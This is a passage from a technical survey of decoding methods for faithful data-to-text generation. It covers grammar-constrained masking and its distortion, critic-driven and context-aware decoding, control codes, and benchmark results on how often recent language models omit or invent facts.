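For 00000, the product of the α values is 1 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so masking raises the string's probability from 1/32 to (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, every α is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. Masking thus favours the texts for which it removes the most probability along the way. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives the same factor and calls the accumulated distortion a projection tax.

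The effect can be large. Park and colleagues prompted Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, for a binary string ending in 1. Without a mask, it produced one about 90% of the time. With the grammar above as a mask, only 30% of its strings ended in 1, because the decoder often started with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

This calculation applies to sampling. Beam search can compare candidates by the model's probability and drop a bad start if it still has a better one. But if every candidate in the beam has started in a way that can only end badly, the result is similar. The stuttering weather reports may be examples of this.

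### Ways to correct the distortion

The correct probability of a next token depends on how likely the model would be to finish validly after it. Park and colleagues call this quantity expected future grammaticality. Write it as c. The decoder should choose each token in proportion to its probability times c. In the example, c is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1, so the correct probability of starting with 0 is

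(1/2 × 1/16) / (1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17

Masking amounts to setting c to 1 for every token that still has a valid continuation, however improbable. But computing c exactly requires summing the probabilities of all possible continuations, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate c or avoid computing it.

The most direct way to keep the relative probabilities of valid outputs unchanged is to sample without a mask and throw away invalid outputs, but this can mean discarding nearly every sample. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 samples were valid.

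Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with masking and updates its estimates of c after each sample. After producing 00000, it lowers its estimate for a first 0, because that sample shows how unlikely a string starting with 0 is to be valid. The estimates eventually become exact, but this can take thousands of samples. On the database task, the first 100 samples were further from the correct distribution than those from plain masking. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also records invalid beginnings and removes their probability from later attempts, but it discards invalid outputs, so its samples follow the correct distribution from the start.

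Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead revise a finished text. Their method takes an output produced with masking, cuts it off at a random point and writes a new ending, again with masking. It then accepts the new version with a probability that compensates for the distortion. In the binary example, if it rewrites the whole string, it always accepts a move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but accepts the reverse move only one time in 16. Every version is valid, and the distribution gets closer to the correct one with each round.

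Another method, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps several partial texts at once. The decoder weights each one by how well it fits the constraint, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to language models and reports that it takes about as much computation as beam search. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for constraints on meaning as well as form. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces computation by checking only some of the possible next tokens, and is fastest when the model already tends to satisfy the constraint. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla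 and colleagues, 2024) accepts some distortion in return for less computation.

Özgü and colleagues estimate c in advance. They sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and train a small model to predict, from the parser's state and the next token, whether the output will be valid. The decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. On grammars for program logic and database queries, the resulting output distribution was on average four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's was, by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself by reinforcement learning while the grammar is in force.

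Most of these methods aim to preserve the relative probabilities of valid outputs, a goal that *AdapTrack* (2025) states exactly. If one valid output is twice as probable as another under the model, it should stay twice as probable under the constraint. In a restaurant text with valid brackets, the correction therefore also preserves the model's errors. If the model gives "city centre" a probability of 5% inside a riverside bracket, even a perfect correction keeps it at 5%. The correction should help with outputs that are valid but degenerate, like the stuttering weather reports. However, Park, Özgü, Anaya Gonzalez and their colleagues tested their methods on tasks such as code, queries and parse trees, so their results don't show how much the correction would reduce omissions or additions in text.

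### What structured output guarantees

The most widely available constraint is the structured-output feature of commercial language models. A developer supplies a schema, written in the common data format JSON, that lists the answer's fields and the type of each. Google, for example, promises in its *Structured outputs* documentation that responses will follow the schema. The guarantee covers only the form of the answer, so if the schema specifies text for the area field, the field will contain text but may name the wrong area.

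Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured form and content separately. They gave 21 models a source and a schema, and asked them to answer a question in the schema's format. This is the reverse of writing text from data, but the same kinds of error occur. In one case, the source described someone as a "country music artist" and the output had "American country music artist" in the correct field, so the output was valid but included a word the source didn't support.

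OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.3% of its answers overall but got only 79.8% of the values exactly right. The best value accuracy of any model was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Exact matching overstates the number of false values, because it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer is "American" and counts correct items as wrong if they are out of order. The benchmark shows that valid form doesn't imply correct content, but it doesn't measure the effect of masking, because the models also received the schema in their instructions.

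Even the guarantee of form has limits. *ExtractBench* (2026) compares structured-output modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with putting the schema in the prompt. On complex documents, 107 of 210 outputs were valid with prompting, but only 77 were valid in structured mode. Most of the drop came from one résumé schema, which produced 26 valid outputs with prompting but was rejected by all three providers in structured mode. Accuracy could also fall when the output was valid.

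For Cotto, a developer could use such a schema to require seven fields, each containing a phrase about one slot, and then join the phrases into a text. This would prevent the crudest omissions, because no field could be missing. The area field could still contain "in the city centre", or "by the river, and great for families". The schema could prevent this by allowing only the phrase "by the river", but then the developer would be writing the text instead of the model.

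## Can each next word be scored for faithfulness as it is written?

A schema or a bracket rule covers only what a program can check exactly. Another approach lowers the probability of words that seem to depart from the input, without forbidding any. *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation* (Lango and Dušek, 2023) does this without changing the generator. It adds a critic, a classifier that reads the input and the text so far and estimates the probability that they match.

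### Multiplying in the critic's probability

Let x be the input, w a possible next word, and c the event that the text matches the input. The decoder should choose w by its probability given c. By Bayes' rule, this is

P(w | text so far, x, c) = P(w | text so far, x) × P(c | text so far + w, x) / P(c | text so far, x)

The first factor is the generator's usual probability, and the second is the critic's estimate for the text with w added. The divisor depends only on words already written. It is the same for every w, so the decoder can ignore it. Lango and Dušek take logarithms and add a weight λ for the critic:

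score(w) = log P(w | text so far, x) + λ log P(c | text so far + w, x)

Setting λ to 1 gives the rule just derived, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding. They used 0.25 for WebNLG, the dataset of RDF triples and texts. They acknowledge that an earlier method, FUDGE, used a similar formula to control properties such as formality.

Suppose the text about Cotto has reached "It serves English food for less than £20 and has a", and the MR gives a low rating. The table shows one step with λ = 0.25 and invented probabilities.

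| Next word | Generator | Critic | Generator × critic^0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.213 |
| low | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.346 |
| good | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| customer | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.049 |
| very | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.024 |

Greedy decoding would have written "high". With the critic, the decoder writes "low".

The weight also limits what the critic can correct. The critic's probabilities for "low" and "high" differ by a factor of 19, but the weight of 0.25 reduces that factor to 19^0.25, or about 2.1. If the generator had given "high" 0.75 and "low" 0.20, "high" would still have ranked first.

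Running the critic on the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the decoder runs it only on the five tokens with the highest generator probability. The critic is also unreliable when the text has only a word or two, so λ rises in equal steps from 0.05 to 0.25 over the first five tokens.

### Training the critic on artificial errors

The critic learns from the generator's training data. Every beginning of a human-written text is an example of a match. Lango and Dušek compared five sources of mismatches. They illustrate these with a ship, the A-Rosa Luna, which has triples for its length and engine. The human-written text begins "The A-Rosa Luna is powered by".

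| Source of the mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| A random word replaces the last word | The A-Rosa operated |
| A random word or sentence replaces part of the text, which then continues | The Cruises Luna is |
| A language model that has not seen the triples supplies the last word | The A-Rosa Luna powers |
| The generator supplies the last word | The A-Rosa Luna is supplied |
| The generator writes a whole text, which counts as wrong from the point where it departs from the human one | The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long |

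They trained one critic on each kind and used each critic with BART-base, which they had fine-tuned on WebNLG. The next table gives each critic's accuracy and F1 on artificial examples, then the results of decoding with it. The entailment score is Dušek and Kasner's metric, computed on the full test set. The last two columns come from five experts, who checked 100 outputs per system without knowing which system had produced them. A major addition is a fact that the triples don't support, rather than a minor error such as a misspelt name.

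| Source of mismatches | Accuracy | F1 | Entailment score | Outputs with major additions | Outputs with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | – | 0.841 | 40 | 25 |
| Random last word | 96.9% | 0.970 | 0.855 | 30 | 20 |
| Random word or sentence, continued | 98.4% | 0.975 | 0.868 | 29 | 27 |
| Last word from a language model | 93.1% | 0.798 | 0.859 | 29 | 23 |
| Last word from the generator | 92.0% | 0.718 | 0.834 | 37 | 26 |
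| Whole text from the generator | 92.9% | 0.714 | 0.839 | 37 | 26 |

Three of the critics removed about a quarter of the major additions. A fall from 40 to 30 in a sample of 100 could be partly luck, but the entailment scores for these critics also improved, and two of the three gains are statistically significant. The random-word critic helped more with long inputs, reducing the share of outputs with major additions by 20 percentage points when the input had five or more triples. The critics had no clear effect on omissions, which fell with one of the two random critics and rose with the other.

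The gains also persisted with a better search method. With a beam of five, the entailment score was 0.852 without a critic, and 0.886 and 0.898 with the two random critics.

Critics trained on the generator's own output hardly helped, even though they classified more than 92% of the artificial examples correctly. One reason may be that accuracy overstates how well they did, since their F1 was only about 0.72. Another possible reason is that some examples labelled as mismatches are true. "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long" counts as a mismatch only because the human writer mentioned the engine first. A critic trained on many such cases learns to tell human wording from the generator's, which hardly helps it find false statements. Inserting random words creates cruder errors, but nearly all of them are real errors.

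### Which words need support from the input?

An earlier method gets its score from inside the generator. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, suspected that a network invents facts when it writes a content word without attending to the source. They tested this on WikiBio, a collection of 728,321 tables from Wikipedia biographies, each paired with the article's first sentence. Frank Lino's table has his birth details and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". From this, an ordinary network wrote that he was "an American criminal defense attorney", which is a natural phrase but has no support in the table.

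Their method, confident decoding, gives each word a confidence score:

C(w) = A + (1 − A) × P_B(w)

A is between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the vector that predicts the next word comes from attention to the source. P_B is the probability of the word under a second language model, which learns the usual template of a biography but as few individual facts as possible. A word therefore scores high if the decoder is attending to the source or if the word would fit in almost any biography. With invented numbers:

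| Word | A | P_B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lino | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| born | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| attorney | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The score affects both training and decoding. During training, the network learns mainly from the high-confidence words in the human-written sentences, so it gradually stops imitating the unsupported parts. During decoding, the network multiplies each word's probability by C^κ, where κ is a learned constant of about 0.65 on WikiBio. This adjustment has the same form as the critic rule, and would roughly halve the probability of "attorney" while leaving that of "born" almost unchanged.

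But A, like the lookback ratio, is the same for every candidate at a given step. When A is high, all candidates have high confidence, including a wrong value. When A is low, the score favours template words over content words, whether or not the content is right. The score can therefore make the network less likely to state a fact at the wrong moment, but it doesn't help choose between "low" and "high" while the network is attending to the rating.

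Tian and colleagues had people rate 500 outputs from each system. In the last two rows, the decoder also writes an empty placeholder in place of any word whose confidence is below a threshold, and deletes the placeholders at the end.

| System | Faithful | Coverage of the table | Fluent | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% | 19.1 |
| The same with confident decoding | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% | 17.0 |
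| LSTM decoder with BERT encoder | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% | 20.1 |
| Similar, confident, threshold 0.5 | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% | 19.3 |
| Similar, confident, threshold 0.8 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% | 18.7 |

The pointer-generator network, which can copy words from the table, became more faithful partly because its output was shorter, since it tended to stop early when its confidence was low. Stopping early is tolerable in a one-sentence biography, but not in text generated from a meaning representation (MR), which has to include every slot. With the second network, a moderate threshold improved faithfulness without shortening the content, but a strict one reduced fluency.

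Most of the gain came from the special training. On an automatic measure of precision, the original network scored 77.59 and the full system 79.52. The full system scored 79.47 without the reweighting step and 78.25 without the special training.

### Telling the generator how noisy each example is

*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) also uses WikiBio, where 62% of the human-written sentences contain information that isn't in the table. Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data gave more precise output but a much lower BLEU score (31.9 against 41.0) and lower recall. So Filippova kept all the data and gave each input a tag, called a control code, that indicates how much unsupported content the human-written sentence has.

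One way to estimate how much of a sentence is unsupported by the table is to calculate the share of its words that don't occur there. A more flexible way uses two models, one that is given the table and one that isn't. Suppose a sentence calls someone "a french writer" and the table gives the profession but not the nationality. After "a", the model with the table puts nearly all its probability on "writer". The model without the table spreads its probability over more words, so it gives "french" a higher probability. A word counts as unsupported when the model with the table predicts a different word and the model without it gives the actual word a higher probability than the model with the table does. The sentence's score is the share of its words that are unsupported.

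Filippova split the range of scores into five levels, each with its own tag. The network learns what sentences with each tag are like, and at generation time it always receives the tag for the least unsupported content. This changes the probability of every next word without a separate score at each step. Here are the human ratings for 200 examples:

| System | Fully faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Fluent | Table cells covered |
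|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 67% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Tags from the two models | 66% | 80% | 96% | 4.5 |
| Confident decoding | 68% | 92% | 95% | 4.1 |

With tags from the two models, the network became much more faithful without covering less of the table. The overlap tags produced more sentences that were fully faithful but slightly lowered coverage, perhaps because short sentences with few paraphrases get the best overlap scores.

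The confident decoding system appears to be the one that Tian and colleagues rated 86.8% faithful, since the automatic scores are identical. Their raters also accepted facts that appeared only in the human-written sentence, so the faithfulness rates in the two papers are not comparable.

Control codes require retraining the generator, whereas a critic can be added to an existing one. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) later applied control codes to graphs of facts. It combines them with contrastive training and assigns them using BARTScore, an automatic measure of how well the graph supports the text. All these codes reflect only what a text adds to its input, so a training text that leaves out the price can still get the best code. Conditioning the generator on that code therefore does not encourage it to include the price.

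### Subtracting what the model would write anyway

Comparing predictions with and without the input can also guide generation directly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call this context-aware decoding. At each step, the language model runs twice on the same partial text, once with the input in its prompt and once without. Each run gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The decoder uses

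softmax[(1 + α) × logit with input − α × logit without input]

This is the same as multiplying each word's usual probability by (P with input / P without input)^α and rescaling. It raises the probability of words that the input makes more likely and lowers the probability of words that the model would have written anyway. When α = 0, the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose that a language model is writing about Cotto and has reached "It is in the". With α = 0.5 and invented probabilities, the step looks like this:

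| Next word | With the MR | Without the MR | Product before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.456 | 0.28 |
| riverside | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.131 | 0.69 |
| north | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.053 | 0.03 |

The MR has made "riverside" eight times as probable, which is enough to overcome the model's general preference for "city".

Unlike a critic, context-aware decoding needs no training. Shi and colleagues tested it on news summaries with α = 0.5 and on questions about a passage with α = 1. The NQ dataset has the original questions and passages. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in the passage with a different name, so the model has to follow the passage over its own knowledge. The table gives results for regular decoding, then for context-aware decoding. For summaries, it shows an automatic score for agreement with the article, and for questions, the percentage of exact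 answers.

| Model | News summaries | NQ-Swap | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 → 93.1 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, gained a great deal. FLAN-T5 had such training and already used its input well. It gained little and did worse on the original questions, which were part of its training data.

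### When the contrast spoils a correct answer

Context-aware decoding does worse on ordinary questions because its formula penalises a word for being probable without the input, even when the input also supports it. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage names Michael Gambon, and the model answered correctly with or without the passage. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

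As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model gives Gambon a probability of 0.80 with the passage and 0.90 without it, and gives Harris 0.15 and 0.02. With α = 1, the products are 0.80²/0.90 = 0.71 for Gambon and 0.15²/0.02 = 1.13 for Harris, so Harris scores higher. The same could happen with a restaurant that does serve the most common kind of food.

Tao and Agrawal's remedy is to choose between the model's predictions with and without the passage instead of always contrasting them. If the two nearly agree and the model is confident without the passage, the decoder uses the prediction made without it. Otherwise, it uses the prediction made with the passage if the model is confident in that one, and contrasts the two only if it isn't. On questions with a misleading passage, Llama-3.1-70B answered 36.4% correctly with ordinary decoding, 26.6% with context-aware decoding and 46.0%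 with the new method. The decoder contrasted the predictions for only 1–2% of tokens, so most of the benefit came from choosing between them.

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on six models. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradict common knowledge but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it turned 12.2% of the correct answers into wrong ones. AdaCAD, which adjusts the strength of the contrast according to how much the two predictions disagree, raised scores by 3.2 points on the contradictory passages and 0.1 points on the ordinary ones.

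Lee and colleagues got better results by waiting for a finished answer. Their procedure samples an answer with ordinary decoding and keeps it if its words appear in the passage. If they don't, it tries up to two replacements with contrastive decoding. This gained 12.5 points on the contradictory passages and 2.3 on the ordinary ones, where it spoiled only 4 of 24,639 correct answers. The procedure is closer to reranking than to scoring each word. Its check suits short answers, but a restaurant text would need a better one, because "by the river" would fail and a text with only Cotto's name would pass.

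Some of this research has a different goal from data-to-text generation. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) want the model to keep its own knowledge when a passage is wrong. Their method raised accuracy in such cases from below 6% to between 16% and 33%. In data-to-text generation, the same behaviour would be an error, because a generator that describes Cotto should follow the MR even if its training data suggests a different price.

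*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) adds a bonus to the scores of tokens the source supports. The bonus can be fixed, grow with the difference between the two predictions, or depend on how relevant each token is at that step. The method consistently improved faithfulness in tests on summarisation and question answering. In a restaurant text, a fixed bonus would apply equally to slots the text has already mentioned, which might encourage repetition.

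### Faithful but dull

Relying more on the input can also make a text less natural. Yang, Si and Lin studied this in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), using conversations where the model receives relevant facts. With greedy decoding, models often copied the facts and ignored what the user had said. Random sampling produced livelier replies with more errors.

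Their method, Collaborative Decoding, combines the same two predictions as context-aware decoding but adds them instead of subtracting one:

softmax[α × logit with facts + (1 − α) × logit without facts]

Here α is between 0 and 1. It rises when the two predictions disagree or when the prediction made with the facts is more confident. The prediction made without them contributes natural wording. A second step reranks the most probable tokens, favouring those that are similar to the facts or attend strongly to them.

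These are the results for Llama-2-7B on FaithDial, a dataset of such conversations. A language model judged faithfulness. Diversity measures how varied the wording is, and creativity measures the extent to which a reply uses the facts without copying long stretches.

| Decoding | Faithful replies | Diversity | Coherence with the conversation | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9% | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 |
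| Top-k sampling | 75.3% | 36.2 | 57.2 | 34.5 |
| Context-aware | 90.4% | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| Collaborative | 90.8% | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 |

Context-aware decoding produced faithful replies, but they relied on copying and were less coherent. Collaborative Decoding was just as faithful, and about as creative as greedy decoding. When people compared replies for creativity, they preferred Collaborative Decoding 5.5 times as often as they preferred context-aware decoding. Its faithfulness comes from the reranking step. Without that step, 85.5% of replies were faithful, a lower share than with greedy decoding.

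Copying matters less for an MR, which contains short values instead of sentences. But a spoken dialogue system also has to respond to what the user just said, so the loss of coherence would be a problem.

### A retest on data-to-text generation

Most tests of contrastive decoding used questions, summaries or conversations. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) tested it and critic-driven decoding on data-to-text generation, using language models fine-tuned for each dataset. The table gives entailment scores out of 100. The last column is their own method, which changes the training instead of the decoding.

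| Dataset | Model | Fine-tuning only | Context-aware | Critic | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | Llama-2-7B | 92.62 | 92.74 | 92.70 | 94.64 |
| E2E | Llama-2-13B | 93.39 | 93.25 | 93.58 | 91.61 |
| E2E | Mistral-7B | 92.64 | 92.28 | 92.80 | 93.43 |
| WebNLG | Llama-2-7B | 79.36 | 79.62 | 79.47 | 83.42 |
| WebNLG | Llama-2-13B | 80.07 | 82.55 | 80.24 | 84.44 |
| WebNLG | Mistral-7B | 84.71 | 85.26 | 84.62 | 86.39 |

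Both decoding methods made almost no difference, apart from one gain of 2.5 points. GPT-4 compared the critic's outputs with those of plain fine-tuning for Llama-2-7B and judged 98% of the E2E pairs and 86% of the WebNLG pairs equally faithful. Results on two table datasets were similar. But on summaries of medical articles, context-aware decoding raised the same model's score for agreement with the source from 46.9 to 52.7.

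Duong and colleagues suspect that critic-driven decoding doesn't carry over well from smaller encoder-decoder models, and that context-aware decoding suits general summarisation better than data-to-text generation. Context-aware decoding contrasts two predictions to correct errors in which the model's prior tendencies override the input. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning on thousands of MRs had already removed most of these errors, but not those learned from the training pairs. With critic-driven decoding, a larger model may assign so much probability to its top-ranked word that a modest λ rarely changes the choice. Duong and colleagues did not test either explanation.

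SCOPE makes unfaithful texts by taking some tokens at random from a model that can't see the input, then trains the generator to prefer the human-written text. On WebNLG, with GPT-4 as the judge, SCOPE's outputs won 30% of comparisons against plain fine-tuning and lost 14%. However, SCOPE's entailment score fell on E2E with the 13B model.

### What a partial text can't reveal

A critic that scores partial texts has to accept incomplete ones, because a missing slot may still appear later. Lango and Dušek's critics learn from beginnings such as "The A-Rosa Luna", which count as matches even though they leave out the length and the engine. None of the five kinds of mismatch is designed to show a text that ends too soon, which may explain why the critics had no clear effect on omissions.

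A critic could in principle learn to judge the end token if it were trained on examples in which that token follows an incomplete text. It could then lower the probability of stopping before the price has appeared. But the generator would still need a good way to continue. Without one, it can get stuck, as happened in the weather reports that repeated "will be be be".

Context-aware decoding changes the probability of stopping, but not reliably in the right direction. Jiang and colleagues show that it exaggerates whatever effect the input has on length. Suppose a text about Cotto lacks only the rating, and the probability of stopping is 0.4 with the MR and 0.2 without it. With α = 1, the products are 0.4²/0.2 = 0.80 for stopping and 0.6²/0.8 = 0.45 for continuing, so the probability of stopping rises to 0.64. Greedy decoding would have continued without the contrast, but now it stops and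 omits the rating. When the MR makes stopping less probable, the contrast lowers the probability further, and the text may continue with content that is not in the MR.

Lango and Dušek found that the random-word critic's accuracy was low for the first few tokens and high from about the fifth. Raising λ gradually improved the output for almost every critic, but it also leaves the critic with little influence at the start. This is a problem if restaurant texts behave like the translations that Wang and Sennrich studied, where the model tended not to return to its source after a wrong start.

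The critic can also pick only from the top few candidates for the next token. Considering 15 tokens instead of 5 barely changed the results on WebNLG (the random-word critic's entailment score went from 0.855 to 0.857), so the right word was seldom just outside the top five. Perhaps an earlier choice had more often left no good continuation. The critic can't undo such a choice with greedy decoding, which is consistent with the critics' higher scores with beam search.

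These methods add computation at every step. For a text of 25 tokens, a critic that judges five candidates per step runs 125 times, whereas a reranker with ten finished candidates runs its classifier ten times. Context-aware decoding runs the language model twice per token, with and without the passage. Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) describe this in *SFAD* as doubling the computation, though Lee and colleagues counted only 18% more tokens, because the prompt without the passage is short. Chen and colleagues instead use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger model checks them at once. They train the small model to draft faithful text, and report better faithfulness and a speedup of 2.48 times. Methods that combine two predictions also need the model's scores for individual tokens, which Tao and Agrawal could not get from the commercial models they tested.

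A stronger weight doesn't remove these limits, and it can harm the text. On OpenDialKG, a set of conversations annotated with triples, Lango and Dušek set the weight λ to 1. The random-word critic raised the entailment score from 0.748 to 0.796, but BLEU fell from 11.7 to 9.7. But they saw no drop in quality when they read the outputs. Lee and colleagues found clearer damage on ordinary passages, where all three contrastive methods they tested scored below standard sampling at the strongest of four settings. When they applied the contrast only to answers without support in the passage, the strongest setting became the best.

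## Do large language models still make these errors?

Most of the generators described so far learned their task from pairs of data and text. A developer can now put the data into a prompt and ask a large language model to describe it. This removes one cause of omissions, because the model hasn't learned the task from thousands of restaurant texts with missing prices. In tests from 2026, the largest open-weight models omitted almost nothing when describing short inputs. Smaller models still omit facts, and even large ones make mistakes with dense inputs such as weather data.

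### Fewer errors on the same data

The first results were poor. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, worried that the models' training data might include published test sets, so they wrote a program, Quintd, that downloads new records from public sources on weather, mobile phones, ice hockey games, health statistics and Wikidata entities. They gave 100 records from each domain to GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 billion parameters. Crowd workers and GPT-4 then separately marked every faulty passage, mostly claims that the data contradicted or did not support. The table gives the crowd workers' figure first, then GPT-4's.

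| Model | Texts with at least one error | Errors per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.6% / 94.0% | 3.18 / 3.90 |
| Mistral | 81.2% / 93.0% | 3.85 / 4.12 |
| Zephyr | 75.6% / 89.4% | 2.58 / 3.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% / 75.8% | 1.39 / 2.42 |

Nearly all the texts were fluent and the prompt had stressed accuracy, but the weather reports averaged more than eight errors each. For the much simpler Wikidata entities, the models rarely contradicted the data but added about one unsupported claim per text. Some errors came from gaps in the data. When a record gave a wind speed without a unit, for example, the models tended to guess one, so Kasner and Dušek added units before the final test.

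*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* repeats the experiment with newer models and GPT-5.1 as the judge. These are the errors per text:

| Model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
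| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on a larger model's texts | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Qwen3-8B averages 1.3 errors per text, compared with 3.6 to 4.1 for the open models of about the same size from 2024, with GPT-4 as the judge for those older models. The judges differ, so the exact ratio means little, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

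The last row shows that a very small model can learn the task without human-written texts for these domains. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on WebNLG, then had it describe 100 records per domain and many variants made by removing parts of those records or swapping values. Trained on these texts, the small model made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 in every domain except weather.

Neither study counted omissions as errors, so a model could have scored well by writing short, vague texts. The 2026 researchers therefore also had two language models judge how much of the data each text covered, using a sample of 60 inputs. The small model trained on the larger one's texts covered more of the data than the other versions of the same size, so its low error rate was not due to leaving things out. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on E2E instead of WebNLG led to similar error counts in some of the simpler domains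 but much lower coverage. The omissions in the E2E texts may be the reason, or the model may have learned from E2E to write short texts.

### Omissions in short inputs

Kochelka and colleagues, who counted omissions, turned questions about Czech and Slovak life into 2,847 inputs of one to nine RDF triples. They instructed nine open-weight models to include every fact when describing each input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Their main judge, Kimi K3, scored faithfulness from 1 to 5.

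| Group | Models | English | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Qwen3.5-122B, gpt-oss-120b | 4.97 | 4.85 |
| Medium | Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 E4B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3.5-9B | 4.94 | 4.29 |
| Small | Gemma 4 E2B, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-1.7B | 4.70 | 1.43 |

A text scores 5 only if the judge finds no error, and a single small error lowers the score by one point. The large models' English texts averaged 4.97, so Kimi K3 found errors in at most about 3% of them. For the small models, the share was between about 8% and 30%, depending on how serious the errors were.

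The score of 1.43 has little to do with omissions. A text in the wrong language scores 1 even if it expresses every fact, and so does one that only copies the triples. Across all nine models, Kimi K3 flagged one of these two problems in 36% of the Upper Sorbian outputs and 0.1% of the English ones. The small models often couldn't write Upper Sorbian at all.

With Kimi K3 as the judge, 0.3–0.5% of the large models' outputs and 7.1–9.7% of the small models' outputs were missing facts, with all four languages combined. These figures are ranges because the researchers grouped the outputs by whether the generator had treated the input as true, false or fictional. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, which agreed less well with people, the rates were only 0.1–0.2% and 2.4–3.2%. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain, but the small models omitted facts far more often with both judges.

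The study has no inputs longer than nine triples. The researchers used greedy decoding and turned reasoning off or set it to low, so the results don't show whether more reasoning would help. They used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only as judges. The only generator they class as proprietary, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, averaged 4.92 across all languages, close to the 4.96 of the best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

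### More facts, more chances to miss one

Longer inputs are harder to express completely, even if the risk of omitting each fact stays the same. For example, a hypothetical model that omits each fact with a probability of 0.5%, independently of the others, would omit at least one fact for 3.4% of inputs with seven facts and 39% of inputs with 100.

In Kochelka and colleagues' experiment, scores generally fell as inputs grew. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 4.95 out of 5 for one triple and 4.81 for four to nine. The points it lost rose from 0.05 to 0.19, roughly in line with the number of facts, which could happen even if the model handled each fact as well in long inputs as in short ones. With Kimi K3 as the judge, gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same at every length, averaging 4.95 for one triple and 4.96 for four to nine. With DeepSeek as the judge, its average fell from 4.95 to 4.66, so the effect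 of length on its scores depends on the judge.

The Quintd inputs are much longer, at up to about 8,000 tokens, but length alone doesn't explain which ones cause errors. The longest inputs are health charts, yet every model in the table above made fewer errors on them than on weather records. A chart has one series of dates and values, while a weather record has several measurements for each of many points in time, which the model has to combine into a forecast.

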